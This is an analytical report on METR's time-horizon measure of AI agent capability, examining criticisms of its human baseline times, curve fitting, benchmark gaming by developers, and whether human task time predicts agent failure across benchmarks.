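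Lewis suggests that HCAST tasks separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than SWAA tasks do. Suppose an HCAST task consists of 50 small steps that must all succeed. If an agent's success rate on single steps rises from 98 to 99 percent, its SWAA score barely changes, but its chance of completing the HCAST task rises from 36 to 61 percent. Steady progress would then look like an acceleration once the longer tasks began to determine the score.

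This is a plausible explanation, not an established one. Reasoning models also arrived in 2024, and a real acceleration would look much the same.

The join has a stranger effect on individual horizons. Lewis reports that editing the results so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its horizon by about 25 percent. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

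A measure of capability shouldn't go down because an agent got more tasks right. But the defect is in the curve, and METR could correct it without new tasks by fixing the slope in advance. An additional success would then always raise the horizon.

### Whose hours

Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the people METR timed, whom it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts, and the tasks used in the 2025 paper had only about three times from successful attempts each. Witkin objects to describing the results as task lengths for "humans" when they come from a few people in METR's own circle.

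Witkin also objects that METR paid its baseliners by the hour, so slower work earned more. They got 50 to 100 dollars an hour plus two possible bonuses. The bonus for completing a task was half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time that baseliners spent on it, and the bonus for being the fastest was the full rate multiplied by the same average.

A person paid 80 dollars an hour for a task that takes two hours on average would get a bonus of 160 dollars for being fastest. A one-in-three chance of winning that bonus is worth about 53 dollars, which the person could also earn by working 40 minutes longer. So Witkin is right that the speed bonus might not be enough to make people hurry.

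However, this assumes that the person has no other paid work to go to. If METR has another task waiting, they gain nothing by being slow, because they can earn the same hourly rate on the next task, with a chance of new bonuses. Kwa and colleagues thought the scheme encouraged people to give up on hard tasks too early, which is a different distortion. The pay scheme may well have affected the times, but nobody has measured by how much or in which direction.

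There is better evidence that unfamiliarity lengthened the times. In the recordings METR reviewed, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding. Witkin also cites METR's repository experiment, in which maintainers were far faster than baseliners, and argues that measuring tasks in baseliners' hours overstates how much of an expert's work an agent can replace.

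Lewis goes further and doubts that tasks have a length of their own. On this account, the time a person needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and their ability, so a less able person takes longer by some constant factor. Lewis could probably recall the times tables much faster than a child could work them out, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a doctoral exam question in mathematics. A "two-hour task" could take a different group of baseliners one hour or four.

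METR replies that it has openly chosen one kind of person, the newcomer to a project. This is a sensible choice for rating agents, which are also newcomers. The repository experiment gives it some support, since the baseliners' times were the better predictor of agents' results.

The objection therefore applies to treating human time as the same for everyone, but not to using a particular group's time as a unit. It is also more specific to METR's measure than the objection about the missing population, because an ordinary benchmark score doesn't rely on human times that could be wrong.

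### Errors that grow with task length

METR's second defence is that the growth rate would stay the same if every human time were wrong by the same factor. Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be so uniform. An expert can't be much faster than anyone else at a task that takes a few seconds, but expertise might save most of the eight hours that a newcomer spends on a longer task. If METR had timed experts, the human times would fall by a larger factor on long tasks than on short ones, and the horizon would grow more slowly.

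If the shortest times are correct and the longest are ten times too long, the measured growth is overstated by about 3.3 doublings. The horizon rose from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes, which is about 13 doublings. The correction leaves about ten, so a doubling time of seven months becomes a little over nine. This is a substantial correction, but the remaining increase is still about a thousandfold, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the figure should not change anyone's beliefs at all.

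In its note, METR defends the long-run trend in the same way. It argues that even errors that depend on task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

The estimate of recent growth is less secure, because the horizon doubled only 6.3 times between GPT-4, at four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5. If the whole tenfold error arose in that range, about three doublings would remain and the doubling time would be twice as long. The note acknowledges a version of this problem, raised by METR's Tom Cunningham: most of the longer tasks have no baseliners' times, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort how much progress appears to have accelerated in 2025.

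The error could also make the chart understate growth. If stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data to check whether they did.

On this point Lewis is closer to METR than to Witkin, and expects a different group of baseliners to shift the whole curve up or down without changing its general shape much. But Lewis expects problems when longer tasks timed by different people are added, because the old and new times may not be comparable.

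### Whether the exponential is built in

*How to game the METR plot* (2025) raises a separate suspicion that exponential growth follows almost automatically from METR's formula. Its author, who writes as shash42, estimated each model's time horizon using only its overall accuracy, the lengths of the tasks and a fixed slope of 0.7, ignoring which tasks it had passed. The estimates still formed a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

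A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the choice of curve isn't responsible for the exponential trend. A crude straight-line fit to each model's results also gives exponential growth. The employee attributed the trend to task lengths in the suite being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores having risen at a fairly steady rate. Another commenter estimated success rates near each task length without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider margins of error.

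The spacing of task lengths results from how METR built the suite, but the steady rise in scores reflects improvement in the models. If the models had stopped improving for a year, the trend line would have gone flat whatever formula METR used, so the trend isn't a tautology. But whether a steady rise in score becomes exponential growth in the time horizon depends on how the task lengths are spaced.

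METR also points to similar exponential trends in other fields. Witkin doesn't accept these as independent support, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. Those are good reasons to give the agreement less weight, but they don't show that the trends are false. Training for a benchmark can also produce real improvement at the kind of work it contains.

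### Training for the test

*How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could game the measure through the 14 tasks in TH1.0 that take people one to four hours, the range through which the leading models' horizons rose in 2025. The paper that introduced HCAST describes each task, so the subjects are public. A company could write artificial examples on the same subjects or buy them from firms that supply training data. It might do so without thinking about METR, since OpenAI was openly targeting cybersecurity and machine-learning engineering with its Codex models.

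Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be an example of the reverse. It passed nearly 60 percent of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes because it passed none of those that take two to four hours. There were only six of these longer tasks, and most were hacking contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, part of the horizon reflected the company's policy rather than the length of task the model could handle.

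A rough calculation shows how much a company could gain. Lewis finds that each additional six percentage points of score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. On the 170 tasks of TH1.0, six points is about ten tasks. An agent that went from passing half of the 14 critical tasks to passing all of them would gain seven, which would lengthen its horizon by about 60 percent. (The gain would be larger if the tasks came from small families, because METR gives those more weight.)

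That is more than enough to overtake a competitor, given that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led GPT-5 by 18 percent. It is much less than the roughly sixfold growth METR reported for the nine months after its paper. Narrow training on a few tasks could therefore decide which company leads the chart, but it couldn't have produced the trend by itself.

The objection that models are trained broadly on programming is harder to dismiss. Companies want their models to be good at programming whether or not METR tests it, so they train them on very large numbers of programming tasks. The horizon may then show how fast AI improves where developers try hardest. METR keeps many of its tasks private and reviews suspicious runs for cheating, but neither precaution stops a model from practising on thousands of similar problems, which isn't cheating.

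Any benchmark in a commercially important field has this problem. It matters most to people who use the horizon as a sign of general ability, since the reason agents improved hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether they can write software.

### Work that a program can grade

METR's reliance on automatic scoring makes the effect of training worse. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a program can do the scoring, so companies can train on almost any task that METR can grade automatically. METR's note concludes that, to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do.

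The figure probably overstates what agents can do elsewhere, a bias that Rein conceded. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus says he thinks much of the recent improvement came from software around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic verification, which helps most in programming and mathematics.

Witkin adds that METR's own data show how much tidiness matters. No model in METR's paper passed more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

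Success on messier tasks of under an hour had risen by about 40 percentage points, so messiness can't fully explain that low figure. The longer tasks must have pulled the average down. Even so, the messier half is closer to real work, and the headline horizon does not show the difference between the two halves.

METR has responded by trying to test work that its suite leaves out and that no program can grade. Its November 2026 update included judgement tasks, in which employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America reported that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the models' poor results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

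Those results support the critics' claim that the horizon can't represent all of AI research, let alone all work. The horizon is still usable for software tasks with a clear test of success, where it was always better supported.

### From hours to jobs

The last complaint is that a figure in hours encourages claims about employment that METR's method can't support. Marcus and Davis praise the technical paper for describing its limits carefully, but say that METR's blog and social media posts dropped the qualifications. Witkin objects to METR's statement that it measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He says METR measures whether AI can sometimes complete contrived programming tasks whose assigned lengths are dubious.

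METR now states in its FAQ that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. This answers the charge that METR itself makes that claim, but others may still be tempted to make it.

Lewis argues that time horizons are a poor guide to economic value, much as sprint times are a poor guide to a footballer's transfer price, even though speed helps. Horizons have grown far faster than programmers' productivity did in METR's own studies. They can also fail to reflect changes that matter. Some engineers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, but horizons showed no unusual jump when they stopped.

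Hours are also not a meaningful measure of work that most people could never finish. Lewis asks what the time horizon would be for an average physicist to discover general relativity in 1915. An average physicist might have failed even with ten or a hundred times as long, so an agent could far exceed the average expert's horizon and still be unable to do what the best people can.

METR chose hours because people would understand them intuitively. If that intuition regularly leads readers to false conclusions about jobs, METR has less reason to prefer hours to an ordinary score. This doesn't make its measurements wrong, and people misuse other benchmarks too. Anyone interested in jobs can test agents on paid work instead, as the Remote Labor Index does with online tasks. In May 2026, Marcus predicted that Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was already too long for TH1.1 to measure reliably,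 would complete less than 20 percent of the index's tasks.

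## Does human time predict which tasks agents fail?

A time horizon is useful only if agents fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. Someone who reads that an agent has a two-hour horizon expects it to do better on one-hour tasks than on four-hour ones. On METR's own tasks, agents do fail more often as human time rises, over a very wide range of task lengths. In studies of other kinds of work, the effect ranges from similar to almost none.

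One way to compare these studies is by how much an agent's odds of success fall when task length doubles. On METR's original suite, the odds fall by a factor of about 1.8 on average. An agent that passes half of all one-hour tasks would pass 36 percent of two-hour tasks and 24 percent of four-hour tasks. A factor of 1 would mean human time does not predict success, and METR treats anything below 1.28 as too weak to support a time horizon.

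### METR's own tasks

For each task in the original suite, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their models and compared the result with the logarithm of human time. A straight line accounted for 83 percent of the variation between tasks. Liu and colleagues got 81 percent using difficulty scores instead of average success.

These figures are high in large part because the suite's tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours. Suppose success averaged 90 percent on the SWAA tasks and 30 percent on all the others, with a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, and length made no difference within either group. A task's group would still account for about two thirds of the variation in success.

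The real data contain a jump of this kind. GPT-3.5 passed 95 percent of the SWAA tasks and 1 percent of the HCAST tasks, and the first version of GPT-4 passed 98 and 23 percent. But HCAST tasks differ from SWAA tasks in more than length, because the agent must issue commands through its scaffold instead of giving a single answer. Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-3 could not format its commands correctly even after a reminder, so it would have failed however short the task was. The suite also has few tasks between 15 seconds and four minutes long, which makes it hard to tell a sudden drop from a gradual one.

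But the jump doesn't explain the whole relationship. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) refitted METR's data with and without the shortest tasks. Doubling the human time divided the odds of success by 1.38 with those tasks and by 1.35 without them. (Both factors are well below 1.8, probably because this fit puts weak and strong models on one curve.) Human time therefore predicts failure among the longer tasks too, though not evenly, since Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty between two and 30 minutes.

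Kwa and colleagues also tested whether messiness helps predict success once human time is known. For each HCAST task, they calculated how far the actual success rate was above or below the rate predicted from the task's length. They then compared this difference with the task's messiness score, which runs from 0 to 16. Among tasks that take people equally long, each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

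Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that human time left unexplained. That figure may be somewhat too high, because METR chose properties it expected models at the time to struggle with. The messiness scores also depend on the judgement of two contractors and a researcher. Still, the effect is too large to ignore when applying a horizon to messier work. A linear adjustment may not hold, though, for work far messier than METR's tasks.

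### Other benchmarks

METR's 2025 survey of other fields used nine existing benchmarks. The relationship between human time and agent failure was strongest on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where it was steeper than on METR's own tasks. METR suspected that the LiveCodeBench problems that take people longer are also harder in other ways. If so, human time can predict failure very well there without causing it.

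The relationship also appeared in the mathematics contest AIME, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody had timed people on the individual questions. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then adjusted the times for the estimated share of strong contestants who would get each question right, from 98 percent on the first to 10 percent on the last. These estimates already include a judgement of difficulty, so they should predict which questions models get wrong.

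On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict the results of GPT-4 Turbo but not those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models did little worse on questions that took people a long time than on quick ones. One possible reason is that some of the answer key is wrong. A model that gets nearly everything right will fail mainly on the faulty questions, which can take people any amount of time. METR suggested further analysis to check whether such errors explained the weak relationship for another strong model, o3-mini.

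Human time most clearly failed to predict performance in video understanding, where models answer questions about a clip. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50 percent only for videos of more than 1,000 minutes. On LongVideoBench, another benchmark, models usually did worse on clips of eight to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 seconds to a minute.

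METR considered whether long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. It ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which labels the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

This result shows that an apparently natural measure of length, such as video length, may be nearly useless for predicting failure, so each measure has to be checked. METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. Finding out what colour a car was takes the same reasoning whether the video lasts one minute or 60. The result doesn't strictly show that human time fails to predict failure on video questions, because METR had no human times for them, and a person can skip through an hour-long video and find the answer in a few minutes.

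### Paid work judged by workers

Mertens and colleagues at MIT tested the relationship on a much wider range of work. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and kept the tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10 percent. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios based on these tasks, each containing all the information needed to do the work. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

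Five models from a pool of 41 responded to each scenario. A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated each response, without being told it came from an AI, and reported how long the task takes people. This produced 60,845 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 means a manager would accept the work without edits, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. The main analysis counts 7 or more as a success.

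Models succeeded 60 percent of the time by that standard. Task length made little difference, since doubling it divided the odds of success by only 1.08. The table gives the success rates that the fitted curves predict, with GPT-5's curve on TH1.0 for contrast. The first three columns average over many models, so the meaningful comparison is how quickly each column falls.

| Human time | Score of 7 or more | Score of 8 or more | Score of 9 | GPT-5 on METR's tasks |
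|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 59% | 34% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% | 26% |
| 30 hours | 54% | 43% | 23% | 10% |

A time horizon calculated from such flat curves would be absurd. The first curve crosses 50 percent at about 100 hours, the second at about two and a half hours and the third at a fifth of a second. The same models would have any of these horizons depending on how strict the rater was. Flat curves also make growth rates misleading. For the leading models, the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, yet the failure rate at a given length took more than two years to halve. Mertens and colleagues prefer the second measure because, when the curve is flat, a tiny improvement in success rate greatly increases the first.

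They considered several reasons why their result differs from METR's. The difference remained when they left out METR's shortest tasks. Errors in the reported times would flatten the curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole gap. Combining many models on one curve could flatten it too, but with few exceptions the models' individual curves were no steeper. The remaining explanation was that the tasks differ in kind. METR's tasks have definite answers, such as a bug to find, whereas much of the work in the survey can be done acceptably in many ways.

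The survey's format probably matters more than its subject matter, which can't be the whole explanation. In computing and mathematical jobs, the closest match to METR's tasks, doubling the length divided the odds by 1.09, almost the same as in the survey overall. People reported an average of 20 hours for these tasks, but the models could write no more than 700 words and had no files to open or programs to run. A response of that length can contain a plan or a recommendation, but hardly 20 hours of working code. Workers also spend part of their time collecting information that the scenario gives to the model.

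The survey is therefore good evidence that human time is a poor predictor of whether a language model can write an acceptable response to a workplace problem. It is much weaker evidence about agents that have to complete the work themselves.

Strict scoring can also hide the relationship, because if an agent fails every task, its failure rate can't vary with human time. METR (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software issues, and 38 percent of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. When METR reviewed some of the solutions by hand, it found none that the maintainers could have merged as they were.

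### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 covers agents that had proper tools and did work the company wanted done. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's success rates for tasks of different lengths. The rates estimate how often agents finished without human help, and the task lengths are also estimates.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
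|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Tasks in the second row are about twice as long as those in the first. The odds of success were lower for the longer tasks by a factor of 2.0 in March and 1.6 in October, compared with METR's 1.8. So human time seems to predict failure on real research tasks about as well as it does on METR's suite. This comparison is rough because it uses only two ranges of length, but it is also the one closest to how people use agents.

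The improvement between March and October is harder to interpret, because researchers changed what they delegated. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 60 percent on routine tasks and 10 percent on unusual ones. If the routine share of the work rose from 26 to 72 percent, overall success would rise from 23 to 46 percent even though the agents had not improved. But researchers may have shifted toward harder tasks instead, in which case the figures would understate the improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers earlier OpenAI data, reports that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks.

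Selection can also distort the comparison between the two lengths. Researchers may give agents full-day tasks only when those tasks look well suited to them, which would make long tasks seem easier than they are. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the earlier data needed at least one human intervention. The success rate for long tasks would be much higher if those successes were counted than if they were excluded.

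The type of task mattered more than a doubling in length. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing code to run trained models, which makes the odds of success about 11 times as high for monitoring. At October's rate of decline, a task would have to become almost 40 times as long to lower the odds that much. Length may explain some of the difference, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter.

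### Why human and AI difficulty diverge

Human time combines several kinds of effort, some of which are much easier for AI than others. METR's experiment with its own code repository shows how much this can matter. The table gives two models' average scores, out of 1, on three issues that each took a maintainer about five minutes.

| Baseliner's time | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score | o1's average score |
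|---|---|---|
| 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 81 minutes | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 93 minutes | 0 | 0 |

Neither group's times predict such different results. Kwa and colleagues noticed that baseliners often got stuck because they did not know a tool or a statistical technique. The models had this knowledge but had difficulty taking in the wider context of a real codebase. A model therefore mostly saves the time a person spends looking up how a tool works, but not the time spent working out how the parts of a project fit together.

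An agent may also be far more likely to succeed at a tedious task than the task's length suggests. Reading a thousand pages or repeating a simple operation can take a person all day, but a program can do either quickly. If the agent has to do the repetitions one by one without tools, though, it could make a mistake on each one, so the task may still be hard.

The opposite problem arises when a task is short only for an expert. The maintainer finished the 93-minute issue in five minutes because they already knew what every file was for. A newcomer's time includes learning this, but it leaves out the years of training that a newcomer from the right profession already has.

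People do some tasks quickly because they are good at seeing and pointing. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate ordinary computer programs from images of the screen, and its creators traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But poor vision can't fully explain the short horizons, because METR found them about as short on WebArena, where agents received the structure of a web page as text.

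Finally, people rely on tacit knowledge, things they know how to do but could not easily write down, such as when to stop and look something up. Kwa and colleagues describe a hacking task in which agents had to open a file in an unknown format. The agents tried one format after another but never ran the standard command that would have identified it. Agents also did badly when they could not easily check their work. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked them to work out a hidden mathematical function without an easy way to test their guesses.

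Training may widen these differences because, as Newsroom America reports, reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction than to work that a program can check. A model may be able to practise work like one task but not like another that takes a person just as long.

### Where human time passes

A good predictor of failure should be available before any agent has tried the task. Human time is, and this is its main advantage over difficulty scores calculated from agents' results. A good predictor should also separate harder tasks from easier ones within the range that matters to a user, not only tell tasks that take seconds from tasks that take hours. Human time does this at OpenAI for tasks of two to eight hours, but hardly at all on METR's suite for tasks of two to 30 minutes.

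The relationship should also hold as models improve. It was about equally strong for weak and strong models on LiveCodeBench, AIME and METR's original suite, but weaker for the best models on GPQA and Video-MME. Mertens and colleagues found nearly identical slopes for the leading models of 2023–2024 and those of 2025, but both slopes were almost flat, so human time was of little use for predicting failure in either group.

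Human time predicts agents' failures least accurately when the kind of work changes. The table shows the main results on one scale. The figure for video is approximate because it is based on a single length for each of the two groups of videos, one minute for the first and 45 minutes for the second.

| Tasks | Measure of length | Fall in the odds of success per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | mostly timed people | 1.8 times |
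| OpenAI's research, March 2026 | estimates | 2.0 times |
| OpenAI's research, October 2026 | estimates | 1.6 times |
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | length of the video | about 1.15 times |
| Workplace scenarios | workers' reports | 1.08 times |

The first three rows meet METR's threshold of 1.28 and the last two do not. In the first three, an agent with tools has to produce something that works, and a longer task usually has more parts that must fit together. In the last two, the model gives one response, however long the underlying material or job. Even in the first three rows, human time predicts success rates for groups of tasks much better than the result on any single task, as the three repository issues show.

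Anyone with records of an agent's work can make the same check before relying on a time horizon. They can compare the agent's success rates on two groups of similar tasks, where the tasks in one group take humans about twice as long. If the odds of success are nearly the same in both groups, a plain success rate describes the agent better than a time horizon does.

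## Does the measure still work for the most capable agents?

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. By February 2026 it was running out of longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1, where the longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 tasks in the suite that were estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

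### The missing end of the curve

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes and a slope of about 0.6. On that curve, the agent passes 56 percent of eight-hour tasks and still passes 37 percent at 30 hours, where the suite ends. GPT-5's curve on TH1.0 had fallen to 10 percent by that length.

With so few long tasks, it is hard to tell where the curve crosses 50 percent. If each of the 19 longest tasks counts as about one pass or fail, chance alone would typically move the agent's success rate on them by 11 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, a change that size near 50 percent multiplies or divides the horizon by slightly more than two.

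The 95 percent interval is also lopsided, running from a little less than half the estimate (5.3 hours) to 5.5 times the estimate (66 hours). The agent passed too many long tasks to have a horizon of one hour, but the results provide little evidence against a horizon of 50 hours because the suite has no tasks that long. The upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the formula past the data.

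METR had tried to prevent this by adding long tasks to TH1.1 in late January, which narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its page, and the highest estimate on the chart was again as uncertain as it had been before the new tasks.

### Why passing more easy tasks shortens the horizon

With so little data at the long end, results on short tasks and details of the fitting have a large influence on the horizon. A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 shows how. METR's program was meant to find the horizon and slope that make the observed results most probable. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions from the same month, it was maximising this instead:

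$$10\,L - \beta^2$$

Here $L$ is the weighted sum that measures how well the curve fits, and $\beta$ is the slope. The second term penalizes steep curves. Such penalties, called regularization, can prevent extreme fits, but METR had no good reason for this one. It fixed the problem by changing the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. The effect differs because flattening the curve is like turning it around a point in the middle of the data. For a strong agent, most tasks are shorter than its horizon, so this point lies to the left of where the curve crosses 50 percent, and flattening the curve moves the crossing to the right, which lengthens the horizon. For a weak agent, most tasks are longer than its horizon, so flattening the curve shortens it.

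Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way, which explains the odd result Lewis criticises. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of less than 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the edited results were strictly better. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The table compares the two curves. The slopes, about 0.6 and 0.95, follow approximately from the horizons that METR gives.

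| Human time | Actual results | Short failures changed to successes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

A few failures on very short tasks make the agent look better at tasks that take days. On the steeper curve, the agent should fail a 15-second task about once in 1,500 attempts. If it fails such tasks even occasionally, the fitting rule penalises that curve heavily and settles on a flatter one, which predicts a failure about once in 115 attempts. The flatter curve also predicts more success on 30-hour tasks.

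METR saw a substantial drop of this kind only for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent whose time horizon is closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. For weaker agents, failures on long tasks constrain the right-hand side of the curve. With enough tasks of 50 or 100 hours, the same would be true for Claude Opus 4.6.

### Other curves

METR tried about a dozen other ways of turning the same results into a horizon. One keeps the usual curve but multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that the agent always has at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing. METR loosely based this number on research into human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another method minimises squared errors. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9 percent success then counts four times as much as one where it predicted 50 percent, compared with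 ten times as much under the usual method. Other methods drop the formula and average the agent's success over tasks of similar length.

For Claude Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50 percent horizon and two for the 80 percent horizon. Most methods gave a shorter 50 percent horizon than METR's own curve did, by up to 35 percent. The choice of method generally changed other models' horizons less.

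METR then tested how well each method predicts an agent's results on a task family left out of the fit. The usual curve with one slope for all agents had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. METR had started from the idea of pulling each agent's slope toward the average, and stronger pulling kept improving the predictions. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed the advantage of a shared slope.

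With the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of a little over eight hours, about 30 percent below the published 12 hours. The test result is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, but not a decisive one. The test averages over all agents and task lengths, and most of those results lie where the curves nearly coincide. Several other methods, including the Weibull curve that Hamilton used, predicted about as well as METR's. A slope that fits the other agents could also be wrong for the newest one, which has hardly any results beyond its horizon that could reveal the error.

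### Without the public tasks

METR keeps about 85 percent of the tasks in TH1.1 private. The public ones are 28 tasks from HCAST, one from SWAA and all five from RE-Bench. When METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, most models' 50 percent horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

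Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench. The table gives the success rates of two successive Anthropic models on the four RE-Bench tasks that the older model did not always pass.

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Improve a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Solve programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run | 25% | 86% |
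| Repair scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

METR concluded that Claude Opus 4.6's successes were probably genuine, although such a large improvement on public tasks could have meant that the model had seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench consists of optimisation problems, where the aim is to get the best score possible, and Claude Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems of this kind.

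If so, the 12-hour figure depends heavily on one kind of task, though cheating did not inflate it. The eight-hour RE-Bench tasks are at a length where the suite has few others. If METR had included five eight-hour tasks that require some other skill, the same agent's measured time horizon might have been seven hours.

### Errors in the human times

So far this report has treated the human times as exact. METR's author considers the noise in them the least certain part of the analysis. This noise matters most for the longest tasks, because a disproportionate number of the tasks with the longest time ratings were rated too long.

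Suppose a suite has 20 tasks that really take people eight hours and five that really take 32. One rating in ten is four times too long, and one in ten is four times too short. Six tasks will then be rated at 32 hours, but two of them really take eight. The suite has no 128-hour tasks that could be rated too short and offset this error. An agent that can manage only eight-hour tasks will pass two of the "32-hour" ones, and its estimated horizon will be too long.

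In its first test, METR lowered every rating above eight hours to eight. Recent models' horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent, but some stayed above eight hours. METR takes this as a sign that wildly exaggerated ratings aren't responsible for the long horizons, which seems fair. The result also means that the fitted curve can give an agent a horizon longer than any task in the data.

In the second test, METR added more random error to the human times, refitted the curves and recorded how much the horizons changed, using 200 altered datasets for each amount of error. It then extended the relationship between error and horizon backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. This requires an assumption about the size of the existing errors, and METR put the typical error at a factor of 2.2 for one timed attempt and 2.9 for an estimated time.

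The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's results in hours. The figures before correction for the alternative curves are calculated from METR's percentages.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, corrected for noise | Private tasks | Private tasks, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Maximum success of 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
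| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The correction brings the four curves much closer together and hardly changes the result for the shared slope. But the correction is very uncertain. Adding as much error as METR thinks the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150 percent. METR could not rule out a true correction of zero, or one of 60 percent. One of the methods without a formula sometimes gave no horizon, because its curve never fell to 50 percent within the suite.

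Counting failed human attempts raises the horizon instead. ErnestScribbler reports an increase of 28 to 47 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. If that is right and the corrections can be combined, the two corrected figures for METR's own curve rise from 5.3 and 7.6 hours to between seven and 11 hours. Nobody has yet fitted a model that makes both corrections at once. These estimates also assume that the human times are right on average. A systematic error of the size ErnestScribbler considered would move the horizon to about five hours or about 28 hours.

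These differences are large for anyone who wants to know what the agent can do, but small on the scale of METR's trend. Cutting a horizon from 12 hours to 7.6 removes about two thirds of a doubling, or less than three months of progress at one doubling every four months. Cutting it to 5.3 hours removes less than five months. The recent part of the trend deserves more caution. METR found that noise in the human times had no substantial effect on 50 percent horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, and an error that lengthens only the newest horizons makes progress appear to speed up.

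### Above 16 hours

In May 2026, a little over three months after TH1.1 came out, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The longest tasks in the suite are less than twice that long. METR added Claude Mythos to the chart when it gave the warning. According to Nguyen and Fithian, this was the last model added to the chart in this form.

Longer tasks solve the problem only temporarily. If horizons double every four months, making the tasks in a suite twice as long keeps it useful for about four more months.

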